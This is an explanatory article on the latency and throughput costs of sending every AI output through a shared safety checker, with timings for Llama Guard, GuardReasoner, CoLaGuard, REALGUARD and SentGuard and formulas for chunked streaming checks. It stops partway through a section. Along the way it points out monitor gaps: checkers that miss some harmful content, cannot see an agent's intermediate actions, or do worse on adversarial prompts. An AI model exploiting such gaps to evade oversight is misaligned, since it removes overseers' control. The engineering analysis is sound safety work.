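# Latency and throughput costs of passing every AI output through one safety checker

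## How a shared safety checker sits in the path of every output

A safety checker is a model or program that reads the output of an AI system, usually a large language model, and either releases it or blocks it. Many organisations now send everything their models write through one checker before a user sees it or another program acts on it. Engineers also call the checker a guard model, guardrail, safety classifier or verifier. The model whose output it checks is the generator.

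Uber runs a checker of this kind around its customer-facing assistants. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user's message goes first to the checker, which compares it with written lists of what the assistant may and may not do. If the message passes, the assistant writes a reply, which may involve looking things up, calling other software and reasoning over several steps. The reply then goes to the checker, and the user receives it only if it passes. Both checks block, so the assistant cannot start until the first finishes and the user sees nothing until the second does.

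NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, also uses a whole-answer check by default. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the toolkit generates and validates the entire answer before returning any of it, unless the developer turns on streaming, which sends text to the user as the model writes it.

Several generators can share one checker. A company might run one model for customer support, another for writing code and a third, rented from an outside supplier, for summaries. Each has its own hardware and users, but all their outputs pass through the checker in one stream. At Uber, a single classifier serves several assistants and uses the lists that belong to whichever assistant it is checking. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells this arrangement as Bedrock Guardrails and offers it for any model, including models that customers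 host themselves or rent elsewhere (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference*, 2025).

### Why builders accept one checkpoint

Complete mediation is a long-standing rule in computer security that a system must check every access to every object, every time. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the rule to agents, which are language models that use tools and act on someone's behalf. Its design includes a firewall that intercepts every prompt to an agent and every response from it. One shared checkpoint is the easiest way to get that coverage, since nobody has to remember to install a separate check on each new model.

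A shared checker also gives an organisation one policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises enforcement from "a single control point", so a central security team doesn't have to configure every department's account by hand. Uber keeps its list of known attacks in one place, so when engineers add an attack found against one assistant, every assistant gains the protection. Auditing is also simpler, because Uber's checker logs each decision with the assistant involved, the policy version and the time the check took.

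Full coverage takes some work. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) instructs administrators to freeze a numbered version of the checker's configuration so that departments cannot edit it. It also describes a setting that stops departments from tagging only part of their input for checking. If the organisation, the account and the individual request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock runs all three and charges for each, so one control point can run several checks.

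Checking every output also doesn't catch everything harmful. AWS says Bedrock blocks "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, so at best roughly one harmful item in eight gets through. Uber's checker reads the user's message and the final reply, but not the steps in between. If an assistant sent an email halfway through a task, the checker would see only what the assistant said about it in its final reply.

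### How a model reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, each about a short word or part of one. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes the two phases of this process. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and saves its intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step instead of processing the prompt again.

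Prefill is one large calculation that keeps the arithmetic units of a graphics processor (GPU, the chip on which most of these models run) busy. Decoding does little arithmetic per token and spends most of its time fetching data from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) reports that if a GPU generates text for one user at a time and takes 100 milliseconds per token, its arithmetic units sit idle for over 90% of each step.

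Most of a checker's work is processing input. The input contains instructions, a policy and the text to judge, while the output can be as short as one word. Uber's checker generates exactly one token, allow or block, so it spends almost all of its time on prefill, the stage that processes the input. About 93% of the tokens in Uber's checks belong to a fixed preamble of instructions and policy, and the server can reuse cached results for that part. On a check of 2,000 tokens, that would leave about 140 to process.

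Some checkers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and every token of it adds computation. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a checker to carry its reasoning in internal states instead of written text. It matched the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, of a checker that writes out its reasoning, while using 22.4 times fewer tokens and running 12.9 times faster.

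Servers use the idle capacity in decoding by batching, or processing many requests together. The simplest method runs a fixed group of requests to the end, but short answers then wait for the longest one, as *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) points out. Modern servers instead use continuous batching, which advances all active requests by one token at a time and lets finished requests leave and new ones join after each token.

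Batching has a price in speed for each user. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of model servers, models the time for one decoding step as

d = p + q·(C/B) + r·B

where B is the number of requests in the batch, C/B is the average amount of text the server holds per request, and p, q and r are constants that engineers fit to a given machine. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the first two terms come to 20 milliseconds and r is half a millisecond. A request running alone gets a token every 20.5 milliseconds, or about 49 tokens a second. With 32 requests in the batch each step takes 36 milliseconds, so every user waits about three quarters longer per token, but the server now writes 889 tokens a second, eighteen times as many. A checker that writes a single token gains much less from this, because the idle time that batching fills is mostly in decoding.

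### Latency, throughput and the slow tail

Latency is the time one request takes. For language models, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, separate the time to the first token from the time to the last. With a checker in the path, users care about when text first appears, which can be long after the generator produces its first token. If the checker reviews the whole answer before releasing any of it, the first visible text and the complete answer arrive together. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives usual targets of 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds to the first token in chat, and under 200 milliseconds for voice and coding tools.

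Average latency can hide how long the slowest checks take. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a small checker for prompts. In one version, the mean check took 53 milliseconds. Half of the checks finished within 41 milliseconds (the median), and 99% finished within 326 milliseconds (the 99th percentile), about eight times the median.

Tail latency also rises first as load increases. Uber measured its checker on one accelerator at between 5 and 50 checks a second. The median rose from about 19 to 25 milliseconds, while the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 checks a second. Uber's objective is 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile, which stayed near 60. A conversation of twenty turns, with a check on each message and each reply, involves forty checks. If one check in a hundred is slow and slow checks occur at random, about a third of such conversations will include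 at least one.

Throughput is how many requests or tokens a system completes per second. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) notes that a server may reach its maximum throughput at a load where interactive users wait unacceptably long. Engineers therefore also measure goodput, which counts only the requests that finish within their latency targets. Agrawal and colleagues similarly define capacity as the highest load a system can sustain while meeting those targets.

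### Adding up one guarded request

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the latency of a guarded request as a plain sum:

total = prompt check + generation + output check + 2 × network trip

The stages run in sequence, so their latencies add. The output check can't begin until the generator finishes, and when the checker runs as a separate service, each check also requires a trip across the network.

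Suppose a generator produces its first token after half a second and the rest of a 200-token answer over the next ten seconds, while each check takes 50 milliseconds and each network trip takes 10. The complete answer then arrives after 10.62 seconds instead of 10.5, a delay of about one percent. But the user, who could have started reading after half a second, now sees nothing for more than ten. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at 6 tokens a second, and this generator writes 20, so without the checker the user would never have caught up with the text. Nearly all of the wait comes from holding the answer back until it is complete, so a faster checker would hardly shorten it. Builders shorten it by checking the answer in pieces while the generator is still writing.

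The sum of the stage times is a minimum, because it leaves out the time a request spends waiting for a busy generator or checker. Adding up parts that were measured separately can also give too low a total. In the *Reflex-Guard* tests, the components of that same small checker added up to 38 milliseconds, while the whole pipeline averaged 53. The sum of each stage's 99th percentile is usually higher than the 99th percentile of the total, since few requests meet the worst case at every stage, although a surge that slows every stage at once can bring the two close together.

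### The slowest stage sets the rate

Every stage in the path adds delay, but a single stage, the bottleneck, limits throughput. Jain (2017), in *Operational Laws*, gives the rule for finding it. The total time a job keeps a stage busy is the number of visits it makes to that stage times the busy time per visit. The stage with the largest total is the bottleneck, and the system can complete at most one job in that much time. The rule holds however requests arrive and however much their sizes vary, provided that as many jobs leave as enter over the period measured.

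Suppose a company's generators can together finish 10 answers a second, but its checker can check only 6. The system then delivers 6 answers a second, and after one minute 240 are waiting to be checked. Doubling the generators' output to 20 answers a second only makes the backlog grow faster. Doubling the checker's speed to 12 instead raises delivery to 10 answers a second, where the generators become the limit.

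If the same checker also screens every prompt, and a prompt takes as long to check as an answer, each request goes through the checker twice. A checker that can screen 6 answers a second can then handle only 3 requests a second.

The busy time in Jain's rule also differs from the latency of a check. A checker that handles eight texts together in 200 milliseconds spends 25 milliseconds of busy time on each, so it checks 40 texts a second even though each text waits at least 200 milliseconds.

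Throughput is sometimes limited by a provider's quota rather than by hardware. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 calls a minute (25 a second) to one of its checking functions, for each account in each region. An application that makes one call for the prompt and one for the answer can therefore serve at most 12.5 requests a second, however many generators it runs. AWS says it may also reject a sudden burst of calls even when the total for the minute is under the limit.

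### Delay, computation and capacity

A safety checker can add little delay but use a lot of computation, or the reverse, so reports that give only one figure can mislead. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which studies models that work on encrypted text, tests several checkers, including the widely used Llama Guard. When Llama Guard ran on a second GPU alongside the generator, it added no delay because it reached its decision before the generator had finished a 200-token answer, but it used about 140 GiB of that GPU's memory. When the two models shared one batch instead, they needed no extra memory for encrypted data, but the batch held only 8 guarded requests, compared with 16 unguarded ones. A check of the whole answer would add some delay even on a second GPU, since it cannot start until the generator has produced the last token.

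Compute overhead is the extra computation that checking needs, as a share of a baseline that must be stated. One checker GPU beside four generator GPUs is 25% of the generators' computation and 20% of the total. Capacity is best measured separately, by running the system with and without the checker. *PGuard* (2026) does this for a plug-in guard for models that handle images as well as text, and reports the increase in time to first token, the increase in time per token and the loss of output throughput separately. The throughput loss is at most 1.73% for one version of the guard and 2.26% for another. Those tests ran eight requests at a time, so they are weak evidence of how the guard would perform on a crowded server.

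Reducing one of these costs does not automatically reduce the others. If the company whose checker runs 6 checks per second buys another identical one, it doubles its checking capacity and hardware, but a single check on an idle machine takes as long as before.

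## What one check costs, from small classifiers to checkers that reason

A builder who knows how long one check takes on an idle machine can work out most of the other figures, including the delay on each answer and the number of servers to buy. Published times range from a quarter of a millisecond for a check that looks for fixed patterns in the text to more than four seconds for a model that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Most of that range reflects real differences between checkers, but some comes from how researchers measured the times.

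### How to time a check

The clock should start when the system hands text to the checker and stop when the verdict reaches the code that releases or blocks the answer. That interval includes preparing the text and, for a remote checker, network time. A program can hand work to a GPU and carry on before the GPU has finished, so testers make the program wait for the GPU before they read the clock to avoid measuring too short a time.

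The result depends on the length of the text, the hardware and the number of texts in each batch, so a tester has to fix all three and report them. The text should come from the system's own traffic. If answers vary from 50 to 2,000 tokens, the tester should time short and long answers separately, since the overall average may not be accurate for any of them. The tester should also report how much of the input the server had already cached, because caching shortens the check.

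The tester then repeats the check many times and reports the median and tail latency. Slow checks are rare, so measuring the tail takes far more runs than measuring the median. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, timed their checker, ARBITER, on 500 prompts and report averages. A 99th percentile from that sample would rest on the five slowest prompts. Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, ran each of their checks 10,000 times, which puts 100 runs above the 99th percentile. They also timed the loop with no check in it, at 12 millionths of a second, so a reader can see how much of each measured time comes from the test program.

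Checks per second need to be measured separately from latency, because sending one text at a time gives a rate that is just one divided by the latency. The fast baseline in the ARBITER tests took 0.067 seconds per prompt and completed 15.02 prompts a second, which is the same result in different units. A server that processes texts in batches could probably complete more. The tester can check by repeating the run with, say, 8 and then 32 texts at once, and recording both the time for the whole batch and the rate. These runs don't measure waiting time under load, which also depends on how requests arrive.

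### What the time consists of

For a checker built on a language model, a rough formula is

time = network + fixed cost + (new input tokens × a) + (output tokens × b)

where a is the extra time to read one more token, b is the time to write one, and "new" tokens are those the server has not already cached. Every written token needs its own pass through the model, so b is much larger than a.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen checkers under the same conditions, in batches of eight, and its results give an idea of the size of b. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), wrote about 3 tokens per check and took 29 milliseconds. GuardReasoner-8B, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 milliseconds. The extra 282 tokens therefore took about 2.7 milliseconds each, which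 leaves roughly 21 milliseconds for everything else. The same arithmetic predicts 77 milliseconds for WildGuard, which writes 21 tokens, and the measured time was 74. For Roblox Guard it predicts 168 milliseconds, but the measured time was 244, so it is only a rule of thumb.

By this estimate, a 15-token verdict takes about 40 milliseconds to write, and a one-token verdict takes less than 3. Shortening the verdict can save more time than switching to a smaller model.

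### From pattern matching to eight billion parameters

The fastest checks use no model. Sidik and colleagues built one from regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a particular form, such as a password key or a bank account number. Running in a single thread with a stand-in for the language model, it took 0.24 milliseconds on average, and 99% of checks finished within about 0.4 milliseconds. Their check screens what an agent is about to send to its model, but patterns work the same way on a model's output. They acknowledge that the patterns miss some phrasings. Patterns also cannot tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

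Small classifiers read the text in one pass and return a score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses them to catch users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions. The system checks questions but not answers, and takes 32.96 milliseconds per query on average. Its models are far smaller than a one-billion-parameter classifier, but a query may go through several stages, each of which adds time: a classifier, a comparison with earlier queries in the session, and a second classifier that looks at how those queries relate.

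Direct classifiers are language models trained to give a verdict without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues trained three as controls for their own method, with one, three and eight billion parameters, and measured 29.36, 49.93 and 67.70 milliseconds per check. The largest model took only 2.3 times as long as the smallest, despite having eight times the parameters. Each output was about 15 tokens long because it contained three labels: whether the request was harmful, whether the generator refused, and whether the answer was harmful. A system that needs only the last label could use a shorter output.

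Liu and colleagues give these three figures as time "per input at batch size 8", which could mean the time for the whole batch or an eighth of it. An eighth is much more likely. To write one token, a GPU has to read all of a model's parameters from memory. Eight billion parameters in the usual 16-bit format take up 16 gigabytes, and an H100, which many of these tests use, can read about 3.4 terabytes a second, so each token needs nearly 5 milliseconds. ARBITER, which also has eight billion parameters, needed about 7 milliseconds for each token of reasoning on an H100. The 2.7 milliseconds in the *REALGUARD* tests makes sense if the GPU processed eight texts each time it read the parameters, although Liu and colleagues do not say which GPU they used.

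On that reading, the largest direct classifier uses 68 milliseconds of GPU time per check and completes about 15 checks a second, but each of the eight users in a batch waits about 540 milliseconds. A text checked alone would get its verdict sooner, but the GPU would complete fewer checks a second.

### Fitting a large checker into 100 milliseconds

Uber sets its checker's time budget as a fixed share of the time the assistant itself takes, which is how it arrived at its target of 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. Pal and colleagues first tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The network trip and the providers' own overhead kept these models from meeting the target consistently, so the team turned to models it could run on its own hardware. It compared five, all from the Qwen family, on requests to one representative assistant:

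| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests approved | General attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |

The smallest model was quick but blocked a third to a half of legitimate requests. The chosen model stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts, so it was faster than models a quarter of its total size. It approved 15% of the attacks, about twice as many as Qwen3-VL-30B, which needed 150 milliseconds. Meeting Uber's latency target therefore reduced safety, although the chosen model also blocked fewer legitimate requests.

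A model this large can meet the target because a one-token verdict and a mostly cached input keep both token terms in the formula above small. The team also limits each check to 4,096 tokens. About 2.1% of production prompts are longer, and the server rejects them before the GPU does any work, so the latency figures leave out the texts that would take longest to check.

The same model had a median latency of 95 milliseconds in the comparison of models and 19 to 25 milliseconds in Uber's later load test. Pal and colleagues credit their new serving design with a reduction of about 30%, which explains only part of the gap. The later figures also leave out network and application overhead, and the earlier ones may have included some. Even within one company, a checker's measured latency depends heavily on what the measurement includes.

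Caching also lets the checker use a longer policy with little extra computation. With only a general description of the assistant, the checker judged 85.7% of messages correctly. When the team added a list of the requests and replies the assistant should handle, accuracy rose to 93.2%, while the share of harmless messages it blocked stayed at 3.7%. The list adds only input, which the server can cache. The accuracy gain is probably smaller in real use, because the team used the same list to label the test messages.

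### Checkers that write out their reasoning

The wording of a request can hide a danger or suggest one that isn't there, as when someone asks how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers have tried to help checkers with such cases by training them to reason in writing before they decide.

ARBITER first writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, using up to 24 tokens for each. It compares the two in up to 40 more tokens, picks the stronger one and returns a verdict with the phrases it relied on. Islam and colleagues timed it on prompts, not answers, using one H100. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt and completed 1.51 prompts a second, while a checker that skipped the reasoning took 0.067 seconds and completed 15.02 a second. A company would need about ten GPUs running ARBITER to match the throughput of one running the faster checker.

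GuardReasoner writes about 265 tokens of reasoning per check. In the *REALGUARD* tests, it took 425 milliseconds at one billion parameters, 622 at three billion and 792 at eight billion, which is 12 to 14 times as long as the direct classifiers of the same sizes.

Shorter reasoning adds less latency. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), cited by Islam and colleagues, found in *Safety through Reasoning* that unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to latency, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. A check that took 100 milliseconds without reasoning would take about 271 with unrestricted reasoning and 135 with one sentence. Sreedhar and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs, an older model than the H100, and software that batches requests as they arrive, so their percentages could be quite different on a server that handles one check at a time.

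### What the reasoning buys

Most of these studies measure accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker cannot score well by flagging everything, because its precision would fall, or by flagging almost nothing, because its recall would.

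Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER three times, on three collections of labelled prompts, and tested each version on all three. Each cell below gives the F1 score of a checker without reasoning, followed by ARBITER's:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.94 → 87.09 | 82.81 → 84.37 | 71.53 → 71.85 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.68 → 81.91 | 87.95 → 88.87 | 71.92 → 68.76 |
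| ToxicChat | 73.74 → 80.06 | 70.25 → 73.90 | 81.25 → 82.16 |

ARBITER scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, by 1.5 points on average over all nine. But Islam and colleagues both added reasoning and used a new training method that gives more weight to the verdict and less to the surrounding text. With the ordinary method, the same two-sided reasoning scored lower than no reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, once by 22 points. They did not use the new method to train a checker that gives its verdict directly, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning.

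Results for the reasoning models that Sreedhar and colleagues trained are also mixed. Islam and colleagues list their scores alongside those of fast classifiers trained on the same data. The reasoning model trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 85.7 on the AEGIS2.0 test, below the fast classifier's 86.8, but scored 83.4 on WildGuardMix, above the fast classifier's 82.1. The reasoning model trained on WildGuardMix scored 0.7 points lower than its fast counterpart on the WildGuardMix test and 1.9 points higher on AEGIS2.0. Reasoning seems to help when the text differs from the checker's training data, which is useful for a checker that must handle new kinds of misuse.

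The *REALGUARD* controls are a fairer comparison because Liu and colleagues started each pair of checkers from the same weights and used the same training settings. Averaged over the three labels, checkers that continued to train with written reasoning scored 0.5 points higher than direct classifiers at one billion parameters, 0.2 lower at three billion and 0.7 higher at eight billion. However, the starting weights came from GuardReasoner, which had already learned from written reasoning, so the direct classifiers may have kept some of that benefit without writing out reasoning at each check.

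A good direct classifier can also match a reasoning one. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 81.10 at judging whether answers were harmful, under the stricter of two readings of its labels, and GuardReasoner-8B scored 80.98. Qwen3Guard-Gen took 54 milliseconds per check, while GuardReasoner-8B took 792.

On this evidence, written reasoning raises F1 by about one point on familiar text and perhaps two or three on unfamiliar text, but it multiplies latency by two to ten times or more. Training data makes a larger difference. In the ARBITER tests, the fast checker scored 81.25 on ToxicChat when trained on that collection and about 72 when trained on either of the others. A builder with a limited budget would probably do better to collect labelled examples from the system's own traffic before adding reasoning to every check. Another option is to use the reasoning checker only on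 cases that a faster one flags as suspicious.

Written reasoning also gives reviewers something to read when a user complains about a blocked answer. However, when two people examined 200 of ARBITER's explanations, they found that in about 15% of them the written comparison did not match the verdict that followed.

### Reasoning without the writing

Supporters of reasoning checkers can reply that most of the time and compute goes into writing, and that a model can reason without writing. Normally a model turns its internal state into a token at each step and then reads the token back in. In latent reasoning, it skips the token and feeds the internal state straight into the next step. The model first learns from written explanations, which its trainers then replace piece by piece with latent steps.

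CoLaGuard, the checker that Sai and colleagues trained this way, uses six silent steps. At eight billion parameters on one H100, it took 342 milliseconds per check, compared with 4,408 for GuardReasoner. Their macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged equally over several tests) were almost identical, at 83.78 and 83.77. Llama Guard 3 was faster than both, at 111 milliseconds, but scored 75.55.

The silent steps account for only part of the 8.2-point gap between CoLaGuard and Llama Guard 3. When Sai and colleagues ran CoLaGuard with no silent steps, it still scored 80.92. The steps added at most about 2.9 points, and probably less, because the model was trained to rely on them. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the training data.

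REALGUARD, proposed by Liu and colleagues, lets the checker stop reasoning after a variable number of silent steps, up to six. In their tests, the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 steps and 57 milliseconds per check, about a fourteenth of GuardReasoner's time. It scored 2.1 points higher than the matched direct classifier. Because the two checkers started from the same weights, this is the best evidence so far that reasoning during the check improves accuracy. REALGUARD did slightly more work per check than the direct classifier but was 11 milliseconds faster, so differences of that size in these tests may be noise.

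Compression does seem to make checkers perform worse when users are trying to fool them. Liu and colleagues ran several checkers on 3,095 adversarial examples, most of them prompts written to get around safety measures. GuardReasoner-8B scored 93.64, REALGUARD-8B 92.60 and CoLaGuard-8B 88.15. At one billion parameters, REALGUARD scored 2.8 points below GuardReasoner, but at three billion the two were level. Liu and colleagues have an interest in showing that CoLaGuard does worse than their own method, REALGUARD, but they also report that two of their three models scored below GuardReasoner. An organisation that expects determined attackers should test a compressed checker on attacks before relying on its average score.

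Silent steps also leave reviewers nothing to read, so REALGUARD adds a second, small model that writes an explanation on request. This takes about 245 milliseconds for the largest version, but users do not wait for it because the checker has already given its verdict. The explanations can be fluent but wrong. In one example, a user asked whether digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose, was fatal, and the generator replied that it was not. REALGUARD labelled the answer harmless, and the second model wrote that the answer was factual.

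### Why figures from different papers cannot be ranked together

Sai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues timed three of the same checkers, all with eight billion parameters, and got very different results:

| Checker | Sai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 111 ms | 29 ms | 3.8 |
| CoLaGuard | 342 ms | 59 ms | 5.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 ms | 792 ms | 5.6 |

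Within each study, CoLaGuard, which reasons silently, is about 13 times as fast as GuardReasoner. Comparing CoLaGuard's time from the first study with GuardReasoner's from the second would make it seem only about twice as fast. Batching probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' times. If Sai and colleagues ran one check at a time and Liu and colleagues divided the time for a batch of eight by eight, the second study's times would be several times lower. The GPU and the software may account for the rest.

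Ratios within one study are safer to compare than raw times, but they don't always hold across tests. CoLaGuard took 3.1 times as long as Llama Guard 3 in one set of tests and 2.0 times as long in the other. Batching speeds up writing output more than reading input, so larger batches favour checkers that write more.

Accuracy scores have the same problem. Sai and colleagues put CoLaGuard 8.2 points ahead of Llama Guard 3 when every test counts equally, but the lead is 14.4 points in their figures if larger tests count for more. The two studies also disagree about Llama Guard 3. On the Aegis test of harmful prompts, Sai and colleagues give it an F1 of 99.50, while Liu and colleagues give it 71.93. Liu and colleagues do report exactly 99.50 for Llama Guard 3 on a different, much easier test, so one of the tables may contain a figure in the wrong column.

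A builder can use published figures to shortlist checkers, and should then time each one with the same texts, GPU and batch size.

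## How checking delays long answers

How soon the text of a long answer appears depends mostly on how often the checker runs and whether the generator keeps writing during each check. The four common schedules are a single check of the whole answer at the end, chunk checks that pause the generator, chunk checks that run while the generator keeps writing, and a check after every token. A chunk is a sentence or a fixed number of tokens.

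*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the first three. Its checker, also called SentGuard, is a four-billion-parameter model that judges an answer one sentence at a time. In the formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, M is the number of chunks, D is the time per check and v is the generator's speed in tokens per second. Writing the answer takes N/v seconds, and writing an average chunk takes N/(Mv) seconds.

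### Four schedules for one answer

With a whole-answer check, the generator writes all N tokens into a hold-back buffer. The checker then reads the answer and takes D to decide whether to release it. The answer finishes D later than it would without a checker, and the user sees nothing before then.

In the second schedule, the generator writes one chunk and stops. The checker spends time D on the chunk, the user sees it, and the generator starts on the next one. Because the two models take turns, M checks add a total delay of M × D.

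In the third schedule, the generator writes the second chunk into the hold-back buffer while the checker evaluates the first. If the checker finishes early, it sits idle until the second chunk is complete. Each chunk reaches the user D after its last token, but these delays do not add up, because every check except the last runs while the generator writes the next chunk. The answer therefore finishes D late, the same as with a whole-answer check.

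A checker that takes longer to judge a chunk than the generator takes to write one falls behind. The amount it loses on each chunk is

Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv))

The second chunk waits Δ for the checker to become free, the third waits 2Δ, and the last waits (M − 1)Δ. The last check then takes D, so

added time = (M − 1)Δ + D

A token check is a chunk check with one token per chunk, so M equals N. Text appears almost as soon as the generator writes it, but the checker has very little time for each decision. At 40 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 25 milliseconds, and SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, so token checks need a different kind of checker. With SentGuard checking every token, a 160-token answer would finish 1.8 seconds late if the generator kept writing during checks and 5.8 seconds late if it stopped for each one.

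| Schedule | First text appears after | Added to the finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer check | N/v + D | D |
| Chunk check, generator stops | N/(Mv) + D | M × D |
| Chunk check, generator writes on | N/(Mv) + D | (M − 1)Δ + D |
| Token check, generator stops | 1/v + D | N × D |
| Token check, generator writes on | 1/v + D | (N − 1) × max(0, D − 1/v) + D |

These times start when the generator begins to write, so the time it spends reading the prompt comes on top.

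Both chunk schedules keep the checker busy for M × D. If the generator keeps writing during the checks, the user doesn't notice that time, but the company still needs the hardware to run the checks.

### SentGuard's simulated delays

To compare the schedules, Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers as if a generator were writing them at speeds from 20 to 320 tokens a second. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. They report these delays:

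| Schedule | Added time at 20 to 160 tokens/s | Added time at 320 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer check | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Chunk check, generator stops | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Chunk check, generator writes on | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens a second, the generator takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so a 36-millisecond check finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, and the checker falls 4.75 milliseconds further behind with each one. The printed formula then gives a delay of 15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 milliseconds, which is more than the 102.5 that Yu and colleagues report. Multiplying by 14 instead of 15 gives exactly 102.5, so they probably counted one delay too few. Either figure is less than a fifth of the 576 milliseconds added by stopping the generator for each check.

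A builder could remove most of this delay with slightly longer chunks. The checker keeps up as long as each chunk has at least D × v tokens, which is 11.5 tokens at this speed, so chunks of 12 would bring the added time back to 36 milliseconds. Alternatively, a checker that has fallen behind could judge several waiting chunks in one call, since SentGuard reads the whole answer so far each time. The delay at the end would then be at most two checks, one already running when the generator finishes and one for the remaining text, or about 71 milliseconds in the replay at 320 tokens a second.

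The replays are simulations based on averages, with no competing traffic. On a busy checker, D also includes time spent waiting behind other requests. Chunk lengths vary too. SentGuard's splitter cuts at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, even in decimals, web addresses and computer code. It would cut "3.5" in two and split a line of code full of commas into a burst of tiny chunks. The checker would fall behind during the burst and catch up on the next long sentence, so text would appear less smoothly than the formula suggests, even if the answer finished on time.

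The 36 milliseconds probably also leaves out part of SentGuard's output. The checker writes its verdict, then a short record of the evidence, up to 64 tokens in all. At the speed an H100 reads its memory, a model of this size needs more than 2 milliseconds to write each token, so 36 milliseconds is enough for about 15 tokens, which covers the verdict but not the full record. A system can release the chunk as soon as it has the verdict, but if the checker writes the evidence every time, it is busy for longer than 36 milliseconds.

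Checking in chunks saves some generator time on harmful answers because the system can stop them early. Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged harmful answers after reading an average of 5% to 27% of their tokens, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer. At 40 tokens a second, 451 tokens take about 11 seconds to generate. But if one answer in a hundred is harmful, the saving averages at most 4.5 tokens per answer, while every answer is still checked chunk by chunk.

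### What the finishing time hides

By finishing time alone, a whole-answer check looks as good as a chunk check with the generator writing on, since both add 36 milliseconds. The user's experience is quite different. The figures below assume a generator that writes 40 tokens a second, chunks of ten tokens and checks of 36 milliseconds:

| Schedule | 160 tokens: first text | 160 tokens: finished | 4,000 tokens: first text | 4,000 tokens: finished |
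|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer check | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | 100.04 s | 100.04 s |
| Chunk check, generator stops | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | 0.29 s | 114.40 s |
| Chunk check, generator writes on | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | 0.29 s | 100.04 s |

With the whole-answer check, the first wait grows with the length of the answer, reaching 100 seconds at 4,000 tokens. With either chunk schedule, it stays at 0.29 seconds, most of which the generator spends writing the first ten tokens. The table uses the same D throughout. A checker would take longer to read 4,000 tokens than 160, but the difference is tiny compared with 100 seconds.

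Stopping the generator for each check makes the long answer finish 14.4 seconds late, but someone reading it would not notice. The system still delivers about 35 tokens a second, and Agrawal and colleagues give 6 as a typical reading speed. The delay mainly affects the generator's server, which keeps the paused answer's KV cache in memory for 14% longer and so has less room for other users.

An agent that needs a complete block of code before it can run anything gains nothing from seeing the first ten tokens early. For such an agent, checking the whole answer at once finishes as soon as the best chunk schedule does, and it takes one check instead of 400. The main reason to use chunks here would be to stop harmful answers early.

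### Reading the same text again

To judge a new chunk in context, a checker usually needs the text before it. If it starts afresh each time, the first check reads 10 tokens, the second reads 20, and the last check on a 4,000-token answer reads all 4,000. The total over 400 checks is

10 + 20 + … + 4,000 = N(M + 1)/2 = 802,000 tokens

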